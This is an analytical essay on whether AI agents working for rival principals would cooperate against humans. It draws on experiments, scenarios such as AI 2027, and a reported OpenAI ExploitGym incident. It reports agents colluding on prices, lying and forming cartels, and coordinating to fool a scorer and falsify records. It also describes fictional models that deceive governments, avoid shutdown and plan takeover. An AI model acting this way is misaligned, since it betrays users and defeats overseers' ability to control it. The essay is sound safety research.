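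The 98% figure covers two kinds of truce, which differ in what they imply about agents' loyalty to their users. An agent that stops fighting and asks a human to decide is probably doing what its user would want, since few people would want malware released to get a program rewritten in Go. The tournament is more worrying, because the agents decided among themselves which user would get their way, and two users lost without having a say.

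Even the tournament did not come close to producing an anti-human bloc. Nobody gained by excluding humans, and the losing agents got nothing. The agents left notes and called for human help, whereas agents planning to take something from their principals would need to hide it. Their users were also not enemies in the way competing companies are, and one Mythos Preview agent that considered locking the others out worried about harming real colleagues. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to cooperate, in which case the truces would reflect that training rather than a general tendency of capable agents to abandon their principals' quarrels.

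A more direct test would let agents of rival principals settle the conflict in a way that harms the principals, benefits the agents and can be concealed. In the same Anthropic team's pricing games, agents for competing sellers colluded to keep prices up. The collusion in principle harmed people, but it served the agents' instructions to make a profit, so it is weak evidence about whether agents would betray the people who instructed them.

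### One agent for each user

Agents that take their users' side can also compete without sabotage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each employee told their agent what to sell and what to buy, and the agents did all the haggling. In one version every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so copies of the same model bargained against one another for different people all week. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

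In two other versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Across 161 items that sold in more than one version, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more, and the median price in the market was $12. The employees with weaker agents didn't notice that they were doing worse. The stakes were small, but the stronger agents used their advantage for their own users, as the argument from rivalry would predict.

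*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well such agents manage when their users' wishes clash but a compromise is available. It compared two arrangements across 77 scenarios, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. In the first, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In the second, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with messaging allowed.

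| What the users shared | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI use, among 4 to 16 researchers | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding software changes before a release | Value of the changes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, when facts about urgent patients arrive over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

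In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Most of these failures look like inaction or bad timing rather than a fight between loyal agents. In the budget setting, many agents did nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message reached its working context. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with about 46% when they reran them without the block.

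Some agents did act against other users, however. In the budget setting, GPT and Alibaba's Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never. A Claude model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgments. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference may help the group as a whole.

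Poor teamwork of this kind would make it hard for agents to conspire, but it probably won't last. The obstacles were mostly unread messages and agents that failed to act, and simple remedies overcame them. In the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts they heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all 24 clinic scenarios, these instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

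The results also give users a reason to replace their separate agents with a shared one. If one coordinator reliably does better for everybody, people who share a budget or a building may hand their disputes to it. Those disputes would then no longer put agents in conflict, and a misaligned coordinator could act against all of these people without needing an agreement with other agents. Norden and Calder would be slower to accept a common agent than the researchers in the test, since each would fear that it favoured the other. In that respect, strong rivalry between principals does keep their agents separate when they would otherwise share one for convenience.

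### The deal in "AI 2027"

AI 2027 is the best-known scenario in which agents abandon a conflict between states. The American company OpenBrain races against China's DeepCent. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems' goals differ, so they "aren't trivially allies", but they agree to support each other against humans.

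The AIs in the scenario encourage their countries to keep competing. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Each government responds by giving its AI more control over factories and weapons. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace agreement under which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two misaligned systems, though the public believes it will serve both nations. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

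In this story, the rivalry between principals fails to protect humans, and it is also the reason each government hands over so much to its agents. The agents keep the rivalry going for that purpose until they no longer need it. The weighted rule above leaves this out because its pact ended the contest and immediately left the principal worse off. An agent that can cooperate with its supposed enemy while still fighting it in public needs to give up very little.

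The story is not evidence that such a deal would happen, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose what the AIs want and so assumed their willingness to bargain. They acknowledge that by this point they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They also explored other branches and are not attached to this one. The story is still useful because it shows that a pact between rival states' AIs is a coherent idea and lays out the steps explicitly enough to dispute.

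In the other ending of AI 2027, the American AI serves a committee of company leaders and officials, while China's AI is still misaligned. The United States offers the Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation, and the AI accepts. The people it was supposed to serve lose the most from the deal.

A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a race in which several American companies are close together. Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, the misaligned Chinese model that receives the copy, chooses to work with it, and the two spread copies of themselves through the Chinese company so that neither can easily betray the other. When American testers conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, Chinese leaders find it easy to believe that Washington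 condemned it for refusing to serve American dominance. Norden could dismiss a warning from Calder for a similar reason.

Later the two systems estimate that a takeover has only a 10% chance of success and decide to bargain instead. They approach Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to its principals. Elara-3 agrees to give them three quarters of the resources in space and reports the whole discussion to the White House. The other two tell their host governments about the accompanying arms treaty but not about the division of space. Hostility between states doesn't stop the misaligned systems from cooperating.

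The sequel is credited only to "Steven", who wrote that Elara-3 turned out loyal partly because he was more optimistic about alignment than the rest of AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar events occur quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs. People play the parts in those exercises, so the results too show what people expect of AIs, not what AIs would do.

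### A war with humans and AIs on both sides

Matthew Barnett, who argued for giving AIs legal rights, predicted in an online exchange that future conflicts would mostly set AIs against other AIs, with humans divided between the two sides. In that case, he thought, it would make little sense to speak of aligned humans facing misaligned machines. He expected AIs to differ from one another in their values, as people and nations do. In his view, wars usually start when the institutions that keep the peace break down, and agents with different values can live together under law.

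Barnett and another commenter discussed an AI that escapes OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. The commenter saw this as a technical failure because the developer had not wanted the AI to escape. Barnett replied that the AI would still be aligned with somebody, though not with the people its developer intended. North Koreans could make the same complaint about an AI that served the United States.

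This picture relies less on inherited goals than it might seem to. Barnett meant that AIs would have conflicts of their own, with humans ending up on different sides, and he said explicitly that he was not predicting that AIs would join existing human conflicts along familiar lines. His view puts the agents somewhere in the right-hand column of the table, or at least in a situation where agents with divergent goals have failed to reach a deal. If their goals left room for a bargain at humans' expense, he would still need to explain why they fought instead, and his main candidate is a breakdown of institutions.

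The other commenter agreed that a rogue AI would probably look for human allies, and that some human groups would be willing to use it against their opponents. But the commenter thought the AIs on the other side might be misaligned even if they hadn't gone rogue, and might not care much which side won. The AIs on both sides could then have less reason than the humans to continue the war, and could settle it among themselves, much as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do. A war that did continue would harm people who had joined neither side.

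The commenter also pointed out that people, like AIs, would find it hard to unite. Humans could protect themselves by refusing, as a group, to give a rogue AI labour or shelter. Existing quarrels make this unlikely, since each group may gain by hiring the AI that the others have shut out. If Calder's agent escaped, Norden might pay it for Calder's supplier list. For a time, such offers could be better for a disloyal agent than joining any bloc, and so keep some agents on the side of some humans. But the agent would work for Norden only until it could get more by joining Norden's own agents in robbing both companies.

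## How alike rival developers' models are

Premise 1 assumes that developers who fail to give their agents the intended goals will fail in different ways. This is less plausible if rival companies' models are very similar.

Models can resemble one another in their errors, their stated preferences or their own goals. If a supplier sends Norden's and Calder's purchasing agents the same forged certificate for a load of oak and both accept it, they make the same error. If both agents say they would rather see a forest protected than a sawmill opened, they share a stated preference. If both would start acquiring computing time once nobody was giving them instructions, they share a goal of their own. Researchers can measure shared errors well and stated preferences fairly well, but Premise 1 is about models' own goals, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

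### How rival models come to resemble one another

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Rival companies collect text from the same web, so their models learn from overlapping material.

In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers people prefer. Collecting people's ratings is slow, so companies train a second system, a reward model, to predict them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The reward models' scores matched the human ratings much less well when the answers were about equally good or the raters disagreed. A reward model can therefore keep favouring one answer where people would accept several. If several companies train on such scores, with similar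 raters and instructions, their models may all give the same narrow range of answers.

Developers also train on text that other models wrote, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because it has spread across the web. Jiang and colleagues found strong similarities between models from different companies, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They suggested that training on other models' text might be one reason, and that companies in different regions sharing data sources might be another. They couldn't confirm either because the companies keep their training details secret.

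Text can even carry traits that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the teacher's output, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, and not only when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a small model from Alibaba. Another team found it in one of Google's small Gemma models.

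However, Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and the student came from different base models, the versions that pre-training produces. Hidden traits might therefore pass between two Claude models that share a base, but probably not from Claude to GPT. The 2026 paper's title claims that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a way of training a model further that uses less computation because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones fixed. The paper concentrates on models that anyone can download, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its further-training service works. Even if hidden transfer turns out to be rare, a company that trains on a rival's output can still copy whatever the text openly shows, including opinions.

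Finally, many products run on the same few models. Norden and Calder could buy agents from two different software companies and both end up with Claude. Customers can't always tell whether two products share a model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Google model with one from a company called Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

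### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. They used published results from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for models choosing among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

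Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on their errors more often than two average models did, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard and 5 on the second. If this pattern continues, which company built a model will matter less as models improve.

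Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has four wrong options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same answer to 65% of the questions, 64% because both were right and 1% because both picked the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. κ would be 0 if their mistakes were unrelated. The published version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also registers near misses.

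Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and scored how similar their mistakes were. They compared each model only with other developers' models in its group, so that successors and copies would not inflate the score. On two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, more accurate models had higher similarity scores. The trend was stronger among models that had gone through post-training, and harder questions explained little of it. Using an alternative internal design called Mamba didn't seem to be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

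Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied largely on multiple-choice questions. Some of the agreement may also come from flaws in the tests, since good models would tend to give the same "wrong" answer when a question is misleading or the answer key has an error.

Shared mistakes are poor evidence of shared goals, since agents with different goals can make the same mistake. But shared mistakes do make rival agents less likely to catch one another's errors. If Norden's auditing agent would also have accepted the forged certificate, it won't report the purchasing agent for accepting it.

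Switching developers may help less than it seems to, for the same reason. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every company used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each company instead used a model picked at random from the researchers' set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared errors don't account for the whole gap.

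### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests have no right answer, and models could differ more on those. *Artificial Hivemind* tested this by giving more than 70 models 100 such requests, 50 times each, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Jiang and colleagues used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with scores close to 1 for similar texts. Average scores for answers from different models were between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a weaver.

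In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues rechecked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using newer models and some of the original data. Their main objection was that Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11 because they have no topic in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark that the original paper had treated as convergence. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

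Some of the similarity remained, though. The original paper's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The river was also more dominant than the first account suggested, appearing in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors and 90.2% of those in the original data, where weaving appeared in only 3.3%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

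The comparison also lacked a human baseline. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may only be reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett had earlier compared models with people, and found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

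Open-ended answers show a model's default behavior, which a small change in the request can shift. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety across all the answers more than tripled, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Rival models may therefore sound alike mainly because users seldom ask them for anything else. Shared defaults could still help agents predict what a stranger's agent will do. That matters for whether similar agents cooperate, but shared defaults are weak evidence of what either agent wants.

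### Shared stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to measuring values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They gave each event x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the formula below matched each model's answers as closely as possible:

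P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability, so equal values give 50% and a large gap gives nearly 100%. The formula fitted larger models better, which means their choices were more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists of values for every pair of models. More capable models had more similar lists, including models from different developers. They suspected that overlapping pre-training data was the cause but did not test this.

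If capable models really do share values, it matters a great deal what those values are. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. An agent that acted on such preferences might readily exclude humans. However, two models that each care most about themselves prefer different outcomes, even if their answers match. In the same data, larger models mostly disliked outcomes in which they gained power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also less favorable than smaller models toward having their values changed.

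These are answers to questions about imaginary events. Mazeika and colleagues found some link between them and less constrained answers. When asked questions such as which single painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had rated highest more than 60% of the time. But these choices had no consequences for the models either.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect how hard a model works. They measured the preferences of seven models and confirmed that these were consistent, predicting 94% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models judged the entries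 without knowing which outcome was at stake.

The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because an instruction stressing how much good work mattered produced the better entry 77% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only about 40% of comparisons with entries written when the prompt mentioned no outcome. Some aversions therefore affect what models do, at least where developers have trained against the thing in question. The broader rankings did not affect how well the models wrote, so similar rankings in two models are weak evidence that they would work towards the same end.

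### What models choose to do

A better test makes models act on their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, including Peter Salib, 2026) gave 20 models from 10 companies pairs of tasks and required them to start the one they chose. It also gave them "free time", in which they could write about anything or use a computer with web access.

| What the models did | How alike they were |
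|---|---|
| Chose which of two questions to answer | Rankings of question types had a typical correlation of 0.79 between models |
| Chose which of two professional tasks to work on | Correlations of mostly 0.5 to 0.6, with several pairs near zero or slightly negative |
| Wrote essays on any topic | 84% of 400 essays had a contemplative tone, with memory the most common topic |
| Used tools freely for up to 10 turns | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns; GPT 5.4 read astronomy news |

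Models were most alike when producing text and least alike when acting. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues that found a similar split. Models from different companies stated almost identical values, with far less variation than people show, but their behaviour often didn't match those values.

Developers probably did not intend some of the preferences their models shared. All 20 models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred abstract questions, like the ones they address when writing freely, to questions people had asked on Quora. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a company selling assistants has no obvious reason to train for this. If unintended tastes can be this similar across ten companies, unintended goals might be too, which counts against the assumption that developers will fail in different ways.

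But preferring one task over another is very different from having a goal of one's own. No one tested whether a model would keep seeking abstract questions against its user's wishes after its instructions were withdrawn. The free sessions came closest to showing what models do without an assigned task, and in them the models behaved differently from one another. The researchers capped those sessions at 10 turns, and weaker models often got confused and stopped early, so some of the variation reflects ability.

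Other tests show that the differences can be large. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models pick from a menu by producing a single label. Before choosing, a model gives each label a numerical score, and the chance of picking label i follows a standard formula from economics:

P(i) = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all labels)

If one option's score is 1 higher than another's, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it, so economists can read a model's preferences directly from its scores. All the models behaved fairly consistently and, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, were averse to risk. But estimates of their risk aversion varied by nearly a factor of four between model families. Two agents that differ this much could disagree about whether to join a risky plan even if they wanted the same result.

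Model families also differed in how readily their agents interfered with other users' jobs under the shared computing budget. Generations within one family can differ just as much, as the older and newer Claude models did in Anthropic's turf-war experiment. An agent's developer is therefore an unreliable guide to its behavior, and two models that give similar answers may still behave differently.

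The evidence suggests that rival developers' models have a good deal in common, but the models' own goals remain mostly unknown. If the models turned out to share those goals, premise 1 would fail at its strongest point, because misaligned agents would be less divided than their developers are.

### Giving each generation different goals

If likeness is a danger, developers could try to reduce it. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an undated, unsigned proposal, suggests doing so between one generation of models and the next. A model too weak to take over might pretend to be aligned, hoping that a later model with the same goals will succeed. Under the proposal, developers would find out which details of training affect the goals a model forms early on, such as the random starting numbers, the internal design or the order of the data. They would then cheaply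 vary those details between generations, while still trying to give every generation human goals in the end. If a later model turned out misaligned, its goals would at least differ from its predecessor's.

Varying goals could do more to prevent cooperation between a model and its successor than among agents that exist at the same time. The three agents that split the humans' 40 units could each insist on a share before helping, but a model that helps an unknown successor gets nothing unless the successor happens to want the same things or chooses to reward the help.

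The proposal pairs this idea with a promise to reward misaligned models that cooperate, and gives a rule for when such a model would do so:

U(reward) × P(humans win) > [U(takeover) − U(reward)] × P(its defection is decisive)

U(reward) is how much the model values the promised reward, and U(takeover) is how much it values a world run by later AIs. P(humans win) is the chance that humans stay in control even if the model defects, and the last term is the chance that its defection makes them lose. Suppose the reward is worth 20 to the model, humans would win 70% of the time, and the model's defection would make them lose 20% of the time. If the next generation shares its goals, a takeover might be worth 100. The left side is then 14 and the right side 16, so the model defects. If varying the goals cuts the value of a takeover to 50, the right side falls to 6 and the model cooperates.

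A deal with the successor could reverse this result. If later AIs would pay the model for its help, the rule adds U(payment) × (1 − P(humans win)) to the right side. A payment worth 30 adds 9, which brings the right side to 15, and the model defects again. The proposal's author thinks a model of roughly human ability would struggle to arrange such a deal, because it would know almost nothing about which later AI might take power or whether that AI would pay. The author is much less hopeful about AIs above human level that exist at the same time, since they could communicate secretly and might prove their commitments to each other.

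The author also concedes that there may be no easy way to vary goals. The task may fix a model's goal however its developers train it, so that every personal assistant ends up with the goal of helping its user. Research on how alike models are adds to that doubt. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that preferences converge because of shared pre-training data. If so, changing the random numbers or data order used in training would not remove the main cause. A developer would also need to check that the goals really differed, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that asking the models would not be enough to confirm this.

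Developers who train a new model on its predecessor's output risk passing on the goals they meant to change. If the limit that Cloud and colleagues found holds, starting from a fresh base model should keep goals from passing through hidden signals in that output, but the new model could still learn them from what the older model openly writes. A misaligned model with a larger role in development could also choose its successor's goals, as Agent-4 does in the scenario AI 2027 when it builds Agent-5.

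## Whether similar agents cooperate

If Norden's and Calder's purchasing agents run on the same model, they differ only in their instructions and in what each has read since it started work. Thousands of rival companies could likewise have agents running on one popular model. If such near copies tend to cooperate, they might form a bloc without the bargaining between unlike systems that Yudkowsky and AI 2027 describe.

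### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a timber yard sells two loads of oak by sealed bid, and each agent can bid low or high. If both bid low, each company gets one load cheaply, and if both bid high, each still gets one load but pays more. If only one bids high, its company gets both loads. The table shows each company's profit in thousands of euros.

| | Calder's agent bids low | Calder's agent bids high |
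|---|---|---|
| Norden's agent bids low | 3 each | Norden 0, Calder 5 |
| Norden's agent bids high | Norden 5, Calder 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that bids low cooperates with the other buyer, and one that bids high defects. If Calder's agent cooperates, Norden's agent earns 5 by defecting instead of 3. If Calder's agent defects, Norden's agent earns 1 by defecting instead of 0. Norden's agent therefore earns more by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Calder's agent. Two agents that reason this way make 1 each when they could have made 3 each.

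If the agents are copies, there is an argument for cooperating. Norden's agent can expect its twin to reason the same way and make the same choice. That leaves only two possible outcomes, 3 each if both bid low and 1 each otherwise, so bidding low is better.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of reasoning superrationality, tested it by letter on twenty friends, using the same payoffs in dollars. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Copies of a model are much more alike than friends are.

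The argument can also work for imperfect copies. Let p be the chance that the other agent chooses as I do. Bidding low is then worth 3p, and bidding high is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Bidding low is better when p is above 5/7, about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is right. Supporters of causal decision theory count only what an act causes. Norden's bid cannot change Calder's, so the chance q that Calder's agent bids low is the same whatever Norden's agent does. Bidding low is worth 3q and bidding high is worth 4q + 1, which is always more. Supporters of evidential decision theory also count what an act is evidence of, and a low bid is good evidence that the twin has bid low too. On a third view, functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, the two agents are two runs of one procedure, and an agent should choose as if it were setting the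 procedure's output everywhere it runs.

Evidentialists point out that pairs of copies who reason their way get 3 each, while pairs of causal reasoners get 1 each. Causalists reply that this only shows that the game favours a certain kind of player, since any single agent with a cooperative twin would have made 5 by bidding high. They add that an agent may know its own inclinations before it decides. If so, it has already learned all it can about its twin from their similarity, and its final choice gives it no further evidence.

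The dispute matters less when agents already want to act together. In the earlier example of a risky attempt to exclude humans, each of the three agents gained by joining only if it expected both of the others to join. Copies can predict one another well because each can look at its own reasoning. Even a causal reasoner does best by joining if it expects its copies to join.

### How alike copies act

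Two runs of one model can differ because language models pick their words partly at random and each agent has its own instructions and history. They can still be very similar. Anthropic reports that when 30 agents on the same model began building a game together, 18 of them created a working branch (a separate copy of the project's code) named "mvp-game-loop". Two of those 30 agents picked at random would have shared that name about 35% of the time, even though the number of possible names was unlimited. In another test, where agents could write fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A choice between two bids leaves much less room to differ than a choice of name or title.

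But similar agents can also all defect. The same Anthropic team had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The agents settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. The twin argument was right that they would match, but this didn't help them because they matched on the wrong choice. To benefit from their likeness, copies would have to reason from it or have a habit of cooperating.

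### When copies are rivals because they are alike

The payoffs in the table assume that each agent cares only about its own company's profit. Suppose both cared instead about the two companies' combined profit, which is 6 when both bid low, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Each agent would then do best by bidding low whatever the other did, and no theory about twins would be needed to explain their cooperation. For the same reason, two copies that both want as many theorems as possible proved, by anybody, are natural allies.

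An indexical goal is one that refers to the agent holding it, such as "I finish my task" or "I keep running". Two copies of an agent can have the same indexical goal, word for word, and want incompatible things, because "I" refers to a different agent for each.

Being alike can make agents compete. Suppose two copies of an agent both need the only free computer to finish their tasks, while a different kind of agent might not want it at all. The computer is worth 10 units to whichever copy gets it, but if both grab it at once, both jobs crash. If the copies always act alike, they either both grab it or both hold back, and neither gets anything. They can do better by each choosing at random. If each grabs the computer with probability r, exactly one of them gets it with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half, so each can expect at most 2.5 units. If they have a way to decide which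 of them goes first, such as a coin toss they can both see or a rule favoring the lower serial number, one of them always gets the computer and they average 5 units each.

Something similar happened in another Anthropic experiment, where agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent such failures, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. The three Claude agents that sabotaged each other over a rewrite were also copies, and their instructions could not all be met.

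Whether copies would unite against humans therefore depends on which kind of goal a misaligned model has. Training that scores each run separately could plausibly teach the indexical goal "I get a high score", whereas a drive to write code that works, like the one Agent-4 develops in AI 2027, is not indexical. Even agents with indexical goals can gain by taking from humans together, as the three agents in the worked example did. They would then have to divide what they took, and being copies doesn't determine how much each one gets.

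### Price fixing among copies

Anthropic also tested whether copies would compete when instructed to. It put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which every seller paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. If buyers go to the cheapest seller, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, so in a single round the price should fall to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed their goods.

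Sellers can collude without exchanging messages because the game repeats. Suppose three sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 14 and share 30 customers equally, so each makes 40 per round. A seller that charges just under 14 takes all 30 customers and makes nearly 120 that round, but if the others then sell at cost permanently, it makes nothing afterwards. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times the previous round's, keeping the price at 14 is worth 40/(1 − δ), so undercutting is more profitable only when δ is below two thirds. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.875 for eight sellers.

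In this calculation, any patient sellers who can see each other's prices could keep the price high, whether or not they are copies. Anthropic treats the result as an effect of agents acting alike. That is plausible, since a seller that knows how its rivals think can predict that they will follow its lead, but Anthropic reported no comparison with sellers running on different models. The pricing game is a kind of repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in the team's other version of that game, agents running on the same model wrecked their own rewards. Small differences in the set-up may decide whether copies collude or wreck their rewards.

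Training also affects whether agents cooperate. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents compete in business. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson concludes that developers will struggle to build agents that cooperate well but don't collude.

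### The Hugging Face incident

In all these experiments, researchers put the agents together on purpose. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, but they found one another anyway. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two accounts published on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

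The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to retrieve the flag. ExploitGym's makers put the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents went on to discuss with each other.

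Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that every agent fetched software from the same internal store. One of them left a request for help there as a folder name on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the later break-in ran on a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were therefore near copies of one another, though they had different tasks.

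The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags without solving anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. To fool this scorer, hundreds of them worked on plans to swap the target program for an easier one, falsify their own records or interfere with the scoring. One agent, which had taken over from the agent that started the board, handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had worked on orders that traced back to that agent.

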